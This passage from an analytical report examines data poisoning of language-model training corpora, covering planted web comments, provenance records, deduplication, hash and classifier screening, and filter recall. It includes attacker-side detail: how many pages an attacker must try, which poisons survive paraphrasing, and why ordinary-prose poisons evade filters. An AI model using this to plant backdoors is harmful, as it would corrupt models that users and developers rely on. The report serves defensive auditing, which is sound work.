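The three filtering steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall figure is about 0.13% of all crawled pages. Most crawled pages never reach training, so if someone planted text on every page with comments, the affected share of the finished corpus would be higher than 0.13%.

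The estimate may be too high in other respects. The 3.4% covers every page where the researchers detected comments, including pages that do not accept posts from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) had forms that need no account. If an attacker could post only on such pages, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.03%. The true value is probably between the two estimates, because many other sites let anyone open an account.

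To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on websites they ran on their own machines. For the estimate, they replaced existing comments in saved pages with planted text. The existing comments had already got past any spam filters and moderators on each site, which planted ones might not do. The 5.5% also comes from one developer's pipeline, so it could be quite different elsewhere.

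They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But the 250 figure comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which used much longer poisoned documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of theirs. Neither study shows that an attack would work with so little poisoned text.

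Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some poisons far better than others. When Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had passed all the filters, gibberish poisons survived in 1.2% of documents, while a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. This makes sense because a good paraphrase should preserve the text's claims.

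Advertisers can also place material on other people's pages, through automated networks that the site's owner doesn't supervise, but this did not give attackers a route into the corpus. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots they found only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads after the page opens and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't wait for it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in sealed frames that text extraction cannot read, and none of the readable text came from advertisers. An outsider's access to a page therefore establishes a risk to the corpus only if the text they add also survives collection.

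Records of origin are more useful to an auditor when they track passages rather than whole sites, because strangers can add text to trusted pages, most obviously through comments. Suppose that 3.4% of the 247 million vouched-for documents have comments. The auditor could move those 8.4 million documents into the group to read from, which would grow to 21.4 million. If that group then held all the poisoned documents, the auditor would need to review about 255,000 documents for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one. That is 100,000 more than before but still less than a tenth of the 3.1 million needed when sampling from all the documents, so the auditor would keep most of the reduction in reviews.

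This only works if the developer records which documents have comments before extracting the text. Extraction merges the article and comments into plain text, which the usual filters judge as a whole. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately during extraction, and giving less weight to pages with open forms. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page so that newly added user text gets closer scrutiny. Site owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. WordPress, a common publishing system, runs on 85% of the pages where the researchers found comments, so changing its default settings could reach a large part of the web.

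### What official guidance asks developers to record

ETSI's *EN 304 223*, a European security standard from December 2025, sets the most concrete minimum for records of scraped data. Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it. The record should include at least the source, such as each page's address, and the date and time of collection. According to the standard, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and can then use the record to check whether a reported attack was in their data.

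Records of where and when each document was collected could leave a developer with much less to read after an attack is discovered. Suppose a newspaper finds that intruders controlled part of its site for one week in March. A developer with addresses and times for all 260 million documents in its corpus can list everything collected from that site in that week and read all of it. With addresses but no times, the developer would have to treat every document from the newspaper as suspect. With neither, the developer would have to search the whole corpus.

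The NSA guidance from May 2025 also recommends that developers keep a signed ledger of changes to their data, where they can add entries but not alter old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and users should check hashes when they download the data. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. The NSA issued the guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cyber centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

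The agencies also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material. It is hard to see what such a certificate could be worth for a web corpus, since even a clean sample of 30,000 documents from the example corpus could not rule out thousands of poisons. A curator could honestly promise that the data contains no *known* compromised material, as the guidance asks elsewhere, but the buyer would still be exposed to anything the curator had missed. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber centre (NCSC-NZ), warns that third-party datasets can already be compromised when they arrive. Hashing such a dataset on arrival would help detect later changes but not the existing compromise.

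Later experiments cast doubt on another of the NSA's suggestions, which is to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the NSA published this advice, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needed.

The agencies accept that web crawls have no original version to hash, and they describe decisions about which domains to trust as "ad-hoc and insufficient". They recommend relying on consensus, an idea they take from Carlini and colleagues. A developer might, for example, accept a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would force an attacker to control many sites, but it seems poorly suited to text, because a developer who applied the rule to whole documents would throw out every article that nobody had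 copied.

The newest guidance, published by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) in May 2026, sets out the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a structured list of the components that go into a system. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists hashes and dataset provenance among the elements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes a group of entries for datasets used at every stage of a model's life. Such a list will help a company find out which of its products used a dataset that later proves to be compromised. It helps an auditor much less if the entry gives only the dataset's name, since a name like "Common Crawl, October 2026" covers 2.16 billion pages by an unknown number of authors.

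The G7 list is also voluntary. SecurityWeek quotes an objection from Nigel Douglas of Cloudsmith, a company that sells software supply-chain security, that documentation written later cannot reconstruct where something came from. Douglas has a commercial interest, but the CC3M comparison supports his point. Five years after the dataset's release, only a third of its images were still available in their original form. A maintainer who had kept no hashes or copies could not have worked out what the rest had looked like.

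### The cost of leaving anonymous text out

A developer could avoid much of this record-keeping by excluding any text that a stranger might have written. How much the developer would give up depends on how strictly it applies the rule.

The strictest requirement for records of origin would exclude the crawled web altogether. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the pool behind Olmo 3. It also supplies all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open datasets. If the example corpus kept only 3% of its documents, it would have 7.8 million documents, or 7.8 billion tokens at average length. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a model with about 390 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations without the resources for due diligence avoid web-crawled datasets until some sort of trust infrastructure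 exists. That is reasonable advice for a company training a small model on its own records, but nobody could build a large general-purpose model that way.

Dropping only the pages with comments would remove about 3.4% of the crawl, and stripping out just the comments would remove less, because the articles would remain. But volume is a crude measure of the loss, because discussions contain questions, corrections and informal language that edited articles often lack. Direct measurements of how much worse a model becomes without discussions are hard to find. The rule would also exclude Wikipedia if applied consistently. Wikipedia supplies few documents, but developers value it for its quality, and multilingual datasets tend to depend on it more than English ones do.

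Smaller languages would probably be hurt most, because they have fewer professional publishers to replace the lost text. They are also the most vulnerable to poisoning. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker needs less material to make up a large share of the text in a language with little text online, and the Wikipedia editions in such languages often have few editors to notice.

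## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

When a page's origin is uncertain, a developer can check whether its text appears elsewhere in the corpus. Most developers do this already, because repeated text wastes training time and makes a model more likely to recite it. Deduplication might also protect against poisoning, since an attacker needs many poisoned documents and copying one is the easiest way to make them. It works well against copies but does little against poisoned documents that serve the same purpose in different words. It can also destroy evidence that an auditor would want.

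Exact deduplication removes text that is identical character for character, by computing a hash of each document and keeping one document per hash. Near-duplicate deduplication also removes documents that share most of their wording, such as one news report under two headlines. Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and a program drops documents whose embeddings are very close to another's.

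The three deduplication stages for Olmo 3 all compared wording. The near-copy stage would also have caught identical documents, but Ettinger and colleagues sped up the whole process by removing those first with hashing, which takes much less compute.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Comparing every pair of documents in the example corpus would take about 34 quadrillion comparisons. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids nearly all of them. The settings below come from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 15-trillion-token collection built from 96 Common Crawl archives.

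The program first splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words. "The cat sat on the mat" contains two, "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

To avoid comparing full sets, the program makes a short signature for each document. It uses a hash function to give every sequence an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Each sequence in A or B is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If the sequence with that number is in both documents, their smallest numbers match, and otherwise they differ. The chance of a match is therefore exactly J. FineWeb uses 112 hash functions, so a signature has 112 numbers however long the document is.

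The program then cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and counts two documents as a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree throughout a given band with probability J^r, so they fail in all b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b, and

P(match) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Sorting the bands brings matching documents together, so the program never has to compare the rest. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues chose 14 bands of 8 numbers each to catch documents that are at least 75% similar.

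Suppose a news agency's report has 504 words, which make 500 different five-word sequences. One newspaper prints it with 100 words of its own at the end. That version has 600 sequences and shares 500 of them with the original, so J is 0.83 and the chance of a match is 97.5%. If another newspaper adds 400 words, J is 500/900, or 0.56, and the chance of a match is only 12%, even though the page contains the agency's entire report.

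A program can separate near-duplicates from less similar documents more sharply by using more hash functions. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used 9,000 hash functions, divided into 450 bands of 20.

| Jaccard index | Chance of a match, FineWeb settings | Chance of a match, Lee and colleagues' settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% |
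| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Lee and colleagues then compared the full text of each matching pair and counted as duplicates only those that scored above 0.8 on two measures of similarity. Penedo and colleagues counted every match as a duplicate. They used fewer hash functions to save computing and storage, and accepted a less sharp cutoff as a result. They also linked matches in chains, so if A and B both match C, all three join one cluster and the program keeps one at random. A large group of similar documents can form many such links, so deduplication removes more of the group than the figures for a single pair suggest.

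MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a paragraph that recurs on otherwise different pages. To find such repeats, Lee and colleagues built a suffix array, a list of every position in the dataset sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages sit next to each other in this list, so one pass finds them all. The researchers had checked 25-token matches by hand and found no false ones, but they doubled the length to be safe and removed only repeats of at least 50 tokens.

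### The argument for deduplication as a defence

The argument for deduplication is that a model learns a planted behaviour only from repeated examples, and that programs can detect these repeats, so removing them will cut the poison count K below what the attack needs.

Deduplication can defeat copyright traps, which are made-up passages that writers add to their work so they can later show that a model trained on it. According to Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, models noticeably memorise a 100-token trap only if it appears about 1,000 times, and ordinary deduplication would remove the repeats. A careless poisoning attack that posted one document on 250 pages should fail in the same way, because deduplication across the whole corpus would leave a single copy, and even 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

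A model needs many examples to learn a poisoned association, but the examples can word it differently, so deduplication may not remove them. The poisons in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, for instance, were different texts. Two separately written articles that make the same false claim may share no five-word sequence, in which case their Jaccard index is zero and no choice of bands will match them.

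Shilov and colleagues measured how much models learn from inexact copies. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and planted half of them in public-domain books, each with nine altered versions. They then continued training four small open models on the books and tested how well the models' predictions distinguished the planted passages from the rest. For comparison, they repeated the training with exact copies. If a passage and its altered versions, n texts in all, have the same effect as ν exact copies, each altered version is worth

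ρ = (ν − 1)/(n − 1)

of an exact copy. In one run with a tenth of the tokens replaced, the ten texts had the effect of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 0.60.

Across the four models, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half of them replaced added 13% to 19% as much. Paraphrases written by three language models added 13% to 34% as much, and those that kept more of the original wording added more. The models mostly memorised wording, and meaning added little.

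The experiments measured memorisation of particular passages. They suggest that poisons in varied wording reinforce each other only weakly, but this may not apply to most attacks, because most attackers don't need a model to recite their text. They want it to respond to a trigger or favour a product.

Graf and colleagues come closer to testing that. In their experiments on product preferences, the poisons were 40 question-and-answer pairs and the test used 20 others, so the shift they found went beyond the planted wording. However, the training data repeated the 40 pairs many times. At the lowest poison rate, the 709-million-parameter model must have been trained on each pair about 140 times, if a pair averages 50 tokens. It is unclear how much weaker the effect would have been with one copy of each.

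Semantic deduplication could in principle group differently worded articles that make the same claim. It would also group legitimate articles on the same subject, so a threshold loose enough to catch the poisoned ones might discard much useful text. It seems even less suited to backdoors, because documents that contain the same trigger can be about unrelated subjects. Shilov and colleagues cite gains of up to 15% in training efficiency from semantic deduplication, but that figure doesn't measure its effect on poisoning.

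### Copies that survive

Even exact and near copies often survive, because developers seldom compare every document with every other. Ettinger and colleagues removed identical documents across their whole collection, but then split the rest into 32 parts and searched each part separately for near-copies. Because they didn't compare documents in different parts at that stage, up to 32 versions of the same document could survive it. *DataComp-LM* (2024) examined a dataset of 2 billion documents that had already gone through MinHash in 16 parts, and found that running MinHash over the whole dataset could still remove 45% of the documents.

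Other developers deduplicate each source separately, which *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes as the most common practice. This is simpler and needs less computing, but it leaves any overlap between sources in place. The SlimPajama dataset itself was deduplicated across all its sources.

Stricter deduplication can also produce a worse model. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated about 36 trillion tokens of filtered text in different ways, then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on samples of each version. Removing near-copies across all 96 archives left 4 trillion tokens, and the model was hardly better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. Removing near-copies only within each archive left 20 trillion tokens and produced a clearly better model.

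Penedo and colleagues found a likely reason in an archive from 2013. Searching for duplicates across archives had removed nine tenths of its text, and the remaining tenth contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages than the text removed. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that thinning clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

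That gives developers little quality-related reason to look for clusters of a few hundred documents, the size that matters for poisoning. Deduplicating each archive separately also means that a page can survive once in every archive that captured it. If someone posted the same poison on 250 pages, one copy per archive would remain. This is a large reduction, but the number of copies grows for as long as the pages stay online.

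Some of the repetition that deduplication removes can return during training. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb method to other languages, describes keeping one document per cluster, recording how many the cluster contained, and using those counts to decide which documents to repeat in training.

### What deduplication has been shown to do

The best-established benefit of deduplication is that models reproduce less of their training data. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4, a web dataset with about 365 million documents. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

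| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The drop was roughly six- to fourteenfold, although removing near-copies eliminated only 3% of the documents. The models also predicted new text about as well as before, and sometimes better. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms from the same models that deduplication reduces memorisation. It also cautions that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates.

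None of these experiments involved poison. Among the studies discussed here, only Graf and colleagues tested planted text, and they found that document-level deduplication did not affect how many of their planted comments survived. A short comment contributes few of the sequences on a page, so two pages with the same comment under different articles hardly resemble each other. Removing repeated passages would suit that attack better, if the repeated text was long enough to reach the threshold.

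A direct experiment would be to train one model on a poisoned corpus and another on the same corpus after deduplication, then compare their responses to the trigger. Ideally, it would cover both copied poisons and separately written ones. Without such an experiment, the tenfold fall in recited text is weak evidence about backdoors, since a model can recite less and still have learned to respond to a trigger.

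### Repetition as a lead

An auditor can use the same programs to find repeated text and inspect it before anyone deletes it. This is hard because the web is full of harmless repetition. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that about half the documents in RedPajama, the collection behind SlimPajama, are duplicates. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 280 clusters with more than 5,000 near-copies each, including one with 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times, even though C4's makers had already removed many duplicates.

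A phrase that appears once in each of 250 poisons would not stand out by frequency alone. It would occur about once per billion tokens in the example corpus. At that rate, it would occur about 600 times in SlimPajama, which has 627 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues found more than 700,000 sequences that occurred at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama, after deduplication had removed near-copies. Some of these sequences may be overlapping parts of the same long passage, so the number of separate texts could be much lower, but the count also leaves out sequences that occurred between 600 and 1,000 times.

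Shorter repeated phrases stand out even less, because so many others are repeated too. *The Pile* (2021) counts 13-word sequences in Common Crawl text, and the thousandth most common still occurs about 20,000 times. The most common are rows of dashes, asterisks and exclamation marks, followed by fragments of page code and standard wording from forum software.

Many repeated texts also have thousands of near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama and searched a twentieth of the dataset for similar ones. They estimated that each had about 4,000 more versions within 14 token edits. One typical source was a set of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template with different names and figures. A group of near-duplicates is therefore also weak evidence of an attack.

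Still, if the poisons are copies, reading repeated text is much more efficient than reading random documents, because one reading covers every copy. The 700,000 sequences, at about 100 tokens each, contain 70 million tokens, which one person could read in about seven months at the speed assumed for documents. That person would have to read random documents for 26 years to have the same chance of drawing one of 250 poisons. Lowering the cut-off to 600 occurrences would lengthen the list by an unknown amount, but probably not enough to remove the advantage.

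Reviewers could shorten the work by starting with clusters that have no ordinary explanation. Lee and colleagues found that the C4 sites with the most near-copies tended to sell many similar products, while those in a news dataset tended to collect other outlets' articles. The same unusual paragraph on dozens of unrelated sites would be worth checking before 5,000 product pages from one shop.

Finding copies is worthwhile even though deduplication would have removed most of them. A cluster of obvious poisons shows that someone has tried to attack the corpus, and the sites involved may hold other poisons in different wording. A developer who deletes the copies without keeping a record can't use them to find those sites. The cluster sizes described in *FineWeb2* would help an investigator, but the addresses of the deleted pages would also be needed.

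### Sampling before or after copies are removed

Removing harmless copies makes a random-sample audit somewhat easier because it shrinks the corpus without removing the poisons. Suppose the example corpus lost 24% of its documents, the share that Ettinger and colleagues removed in their search for near-copies, and all 250 poisons survived. N would fall to about 198 million, and the poison rate would rise from 1 in 1.04 million to 1 in 790,000. The auditor would still have to read 1.19% of the corpus for a 95% chance of drawing a poison, since that share depends only on K. But that would be 2.4 million documents instead of 3.1 million, which would save one reader about six of the 26 years.

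If the attacker used copies, deduplication can make the audit much harder without stopping the attack. Suppose the corpus contains 2,500 poisoned documents, made up of 250 different texts with ten copies each. Before deduplication, a random sample of 312,000 documents has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Deduplication leaves 250 poisoned documents, which is still enough for the gibberish backdoor. Even though the corpus is now smaller, the auditor needs a sample of 2.4 million documents for the same chance of finding one, more than seven times as many as before.

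It is therefore safer to sample the filtered documents before deduplication and train on the deduplicated set. If each document's duplicate cluster is recorded, reviewers can skip copies of texts they have already read.

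## Screening every document for stated signs

Deduplication programs already go through every document in a corpus, looking for repetition. A program can look for other signs in the same way, such as a particular file, a phrase or a style of writing, as long as someone can describe the sign or supply examples of it. No document goes unread, so a poison can escape only if the program fails to recognise it. With a recognition rate of s and a false-flag rate of φ, the average results are

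poisons caught = s × K,
poisons missed = (1 − s) × K,
false flags = φ × (N − K).

### What it costs to read everything

Computers can screen a whole corpus because checking for a sign takes far less work than careful reading, and thousands of machines can share the job. Penedo and colleagues ran a small classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb to pick out educational pages. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100s, chips widely used for AI. At the same speed, one H100 would process the example corpus in 104 hours.

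Larger models cost more to run. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used a keyword list followed by a classifier to remove text about dangerous biology from a corpus of about 550 billion tokens. The run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, with a general-purpose language model would cost about $46 million. The next table scales these figures to the example corpus by token count, assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour.

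| Who or what reads the documents | Work for the example corpus | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one minute per document | 2,170 working years | – |
| Small classifier, as for FineWeb-Edu | 104 chip-hours | $300 |
| Keyword list and classifier, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 1,360 chip-hours | $4,100 |
| General-purpose language model, as priced in *LittleLearner* | – | $9.2 million |

The first two automated methods take little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much as training the model did.

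### Lists of known items

A program can find copies of a known harmful file by comparing hashes. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion captioned web images that developers had used to train image generators. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of confirmed abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, these hashes allowed the researchers to search without viewing any images.

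404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The validated images were about one in every 5.8 million in the dataset. A random sample would need about 17 million images for a 95% chance of containing at least one, and most US institutions are not legally allowed to view such images to check them.

According to the AI Incident Database, Thiel's team checked only links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, so it could have missed images that the classifier considered harmless. LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, later checked the rest. LAION (2024) compared 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and 3,114 more from Thiel, with the hashes of the dataset's images, and found 2,236 matches. It had computed the dataset's hashes the year before to detect altered images, in response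 to Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning, and could reuse them for this search.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the matching links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that were already on a list, and the lists had large gaps. At most 1,147 of the matches came from the two organisations' 16.2 million hashes, so nearly half came only from Thiel's much shorter list. One likely reason is that Thiel also used perceptual hashes, which can match resized copies.

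A list of known poisoned documents would suffer more from the same weakness. Abuse images circulate for years, so hashes of known images keep matching new copies. An attacker poisoning a language model can write new text, which no list will contain until someone discovers the attack.

### Looking up a phrase

An auditor who learns of a suspicious phrase can use a full-text index to find every document that contains it, without scanning the corpus again. The simplest kind records which documents contain each word, like the index of a book. The suffix array that Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages can also serve as an index. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can therefore look up a phrase by checking the middle of the list to see which half the phrase falls in, then repeating this on that half. For the 260 billion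 tokens of the example corpus, this takes about 38 steps, since 2³⁸ is about 275 billion. The list would take up about 1.3 terabytes, at five bytes per position.

Searching an index for an exact phrase finds every document that contains it, a recognition rate of 100%. The search also returns harmless documents that contain the phrase, and there could be many of these if an attacker chose ordinary-looking text as a trigger. The auditor also needs some clue about which phrase to search for, such as a report of an attack or suspicious behaviour in a trained model.

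Searching for known sources works in much the same way, and it has already found material that people put online to disrupt AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied online communities opposed to AI and the tools they use. Some are tarpits, which trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Another tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers looked for pages from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb.

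Even if all 564 documents were in a single archive the size of Common Crawl's latest, they would make up only about one page in 3.8 million. The true number of such pages is probably higher, because a search by address finds nothing from sites that nobody has disclosed. (Their presence in an archive doesn't show that they would change a model's behaviour.)

### A scan for working passwords

A program can also search for a pattern when the exact text is unknown. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, used 20 servers to scan the 2.67 billion pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. Its program looked for strings formatted like passwords or API keys, which are codes that give one program access to another, and tried to log in with each one. It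 found 11,908 different credentials that still worked, on 2.76 million pages.

The title overstates the connection with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, because Truffle had no access to DeepSeek's training data. The scan also covered the code behind each page, where website developers had left many of the credentials. Text extraction removes much of that code, so a corpus for training language models would probably contain fewer credentials.

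A much smaller search could have shown that the archive contained working credentials. About one page in 970 had one, so a random sample of 2,900 pages would have had a 95% chance of including such a page. The full scan was valuable because it could list nearly all the credentials, not just the most widely copied ones. One key appeared 57,029 times, but 37% of the credentials each appeared on only one page.

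| Search | Number found | Rate | Random sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated abuse images in LAION-5B | 1,008 | 1 in 5.8 million | 17 million |
| All matches with known hashes in LAION-5B | 2,236 | 1 in 2.6 million | 7.8 million |
| Pages with a working credential in Common Crawl | 2.76 million | 1 in 970 | 2,900 |
| Credentials that appeared on only one page | about 4,400 | 1 in 606,000 | 1.8 million |

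Both searches used a precise sign and an independent way to confirm each result, by checking whether a hash matched or a password worked. Leon notes that strings that only resembled credentials far outnumbered the working ones, but the login test removed them automatically. An auditor looking for an unknown poison usually has no such test.

### Classifiers in stages

When nobody can state a sign exactly, a classifier can learn it from labelled examples. To save compute, developers have a large model label a sample, then train a much smaller one to reproduce its labels. Penedo and colleagues had a model with 70 billion parameters score 460,000 pages for educational value, then used the scores to train the small classifier they ran on all of FineWeb. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes the same method on a larger scale, in which a model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million documents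 and a model with 0.5 billion was trained on the labels. Training the small model on 12 billion tokens worked about as well as training it on 82 billion.

This works for educational pages because a random sample contains plenty of them. A random sample of 460,000 pages from the example corpus would contain 0.44 poisons on average, so the expensive model would probably have none to label. A sample of 104.6 million documents would contain only about 100. Developers therefore have to make their own examples to train a classifier for poisons, and the classifier may recognise only poisons that resemble those examples.

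Developers can also run the checks that need the least computation first and pass only suspicious documents to the next check. O'Brien and colleagues first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then searched the corpus for documents containing at least two of those terms. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and needed no further review. The rest could go to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which separated text about the dangerous topics from text that only used some of the same words.

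If the first stage costs c₁ per document and passes on a share e of the documents to a second stage that costs c₂, the total cost is

N × (c₁ + e × c₂).

With e at 8.4%, the classifier reads about a twelfth of the corpus. The two stages together flag a poison only if both do, so the combined rates are

s = s₁ × s₂ and φ = φ₁ × φ₂,

where s₂ and φ₂ apply to the documents that the first stage passes on. This reduces false flags but also misses more poisons. Two stages that each recognise 95% of the poisons they examine recognise only 90% between them, and no classifier can make up for a keyword list that lets most poisons through.

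### Discarding every flagged document

Suppose a screening program recognises 90% of poisons and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents. In the example corpus, it would flag 225 of the 250 poisons and about 260,000 harmless documents. Only one flag in about 1,160 would be correct, so the flags would be useless as an alarm. For half of them to be correct, the program would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 1.2 million harmless documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), a study of poisoned documents in search systems, acknowledges the same problem and recommends treating its program's alerts as candidates for further checks.

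But a screen with too many false positives to be useful as an alarm can still work as a filter, because a developer can discard every flagged document without knowing which flags are correct. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave about 25 poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 were too few for the gibberish backdoor, so 25 should be harmless in that setting.

Developers already discard much larger shares. After removing the known matches, LAION also dropped links that had both suspicious keywords and a very high score from its classifier for unsafe images. This removed 65 million links, or 1.12% of the dataset, and presumably very few of them led to abuse images. Removing so many links also let other people clean their own copies by comparing the old and new versions, without learning which of the missing links led to illegal material.

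O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter used only the keyword list. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and they replaced the lost text by repeating some of the remaining documents. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A filter can still do harm if its false flags are concentrated in one language or subject, because 0.1% of a corpus could be most of its text in that language or subject.

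The discarded documents are also a good place to look for evidence of an attack. A random sample of about 3,400 of the 260,000 flagged documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. A sample from the whole corpus would need 3.1 million documents for the same chance. When false flags greatly outnumber correct ones, screening first reduces the reading by a factor of about s/φ, which is 900 here. One person could read the smaller sample in less than two weeks. At the price given in *LittleLearner*, a general-purpose language model could read all 260,000 flagged documents for about $9,200. The person or the model would still have to recognise a poisoned document.

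### Whether a filter has to be nearly perfect

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need "near-perfect recall", meaning a recognition rate close to 100%, because attackers need so few poisons. This is true of some attacks but not of small ones. If an attack needs K₀ poisons to survive the filter, the attacker has to plant an average of

K = K₀ / (1 − s).

The next table applies this to an attack that needs 250 surviving poisons in the example corpus. The last column shows how many documents an auditor would need to draw at random, before filtering, for a 95% chance of including at least one poison.

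| Recognition rate of the filter | Poisons the attacker must plant | Random sample needed before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 3.1 million |
| 50% | 500 | 1.55 million |
| 90% | 2,500 | 311,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 31,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 3,100 |

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents lets one in ten through, so an attacker would need ten times as many attempts. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned comments into a corpus. Adding this filter would raise the range to between 1 million and 10 million pages.

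The larger attack is also easier to notice. A random sample of 311,000 documents from the unfiltered corpus would have a 95% chance of including a poison. Sampling the documents the filter discarded would take only 350 for the same chance, because they would include about 2,250 of the 2,500 poisons. An auditor who sampled only the filtered corpus would lose this advantage, because just 250 poisons would be left in it.

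How good the filter has to be depends on how many more poisons the attacker plants than the attack needs. To bring K poisons down to a harmless number H, it must recognise a share of

s = 1 − H/K.

If an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents and 100 would be harmless, a filter that recognizes 60% of them is enough on average. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 poisons in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. A filter would have to recognize 99.5% of those to cut them to 2,500, and in their run with 2,500 poisons the agent still produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts. Filtering would therefore need to be near-perfect against an attack of that size, but about one document in 200 would be a poison, so a random sample of 600 would probably contain at least one. It makes sense to use both checks, because sampling is most useful against large attacks and filtering against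 small ones.

All of this assumes that the filter recognises the poison reasonably often. Hu and colleagues' second argument, which is harder to answer, is that their most effective poisons were ordinary prose, with few unusual features for a filter to detect. If s is close to zero, the attacker needs hardly any extra poisons, and the sample needed stays near 3.1 million.

### Filters that miss most of the poison

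Recognition rates close to zero occur in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain through the public filtering rules for StarCoder2, a model that writes code. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. As a poison filter, those rules would have a recognition rate of 6.4% and a false-flag rate of 5.0%. An attacker who needed 250 poisons to survive the filter would have to plant only 267.

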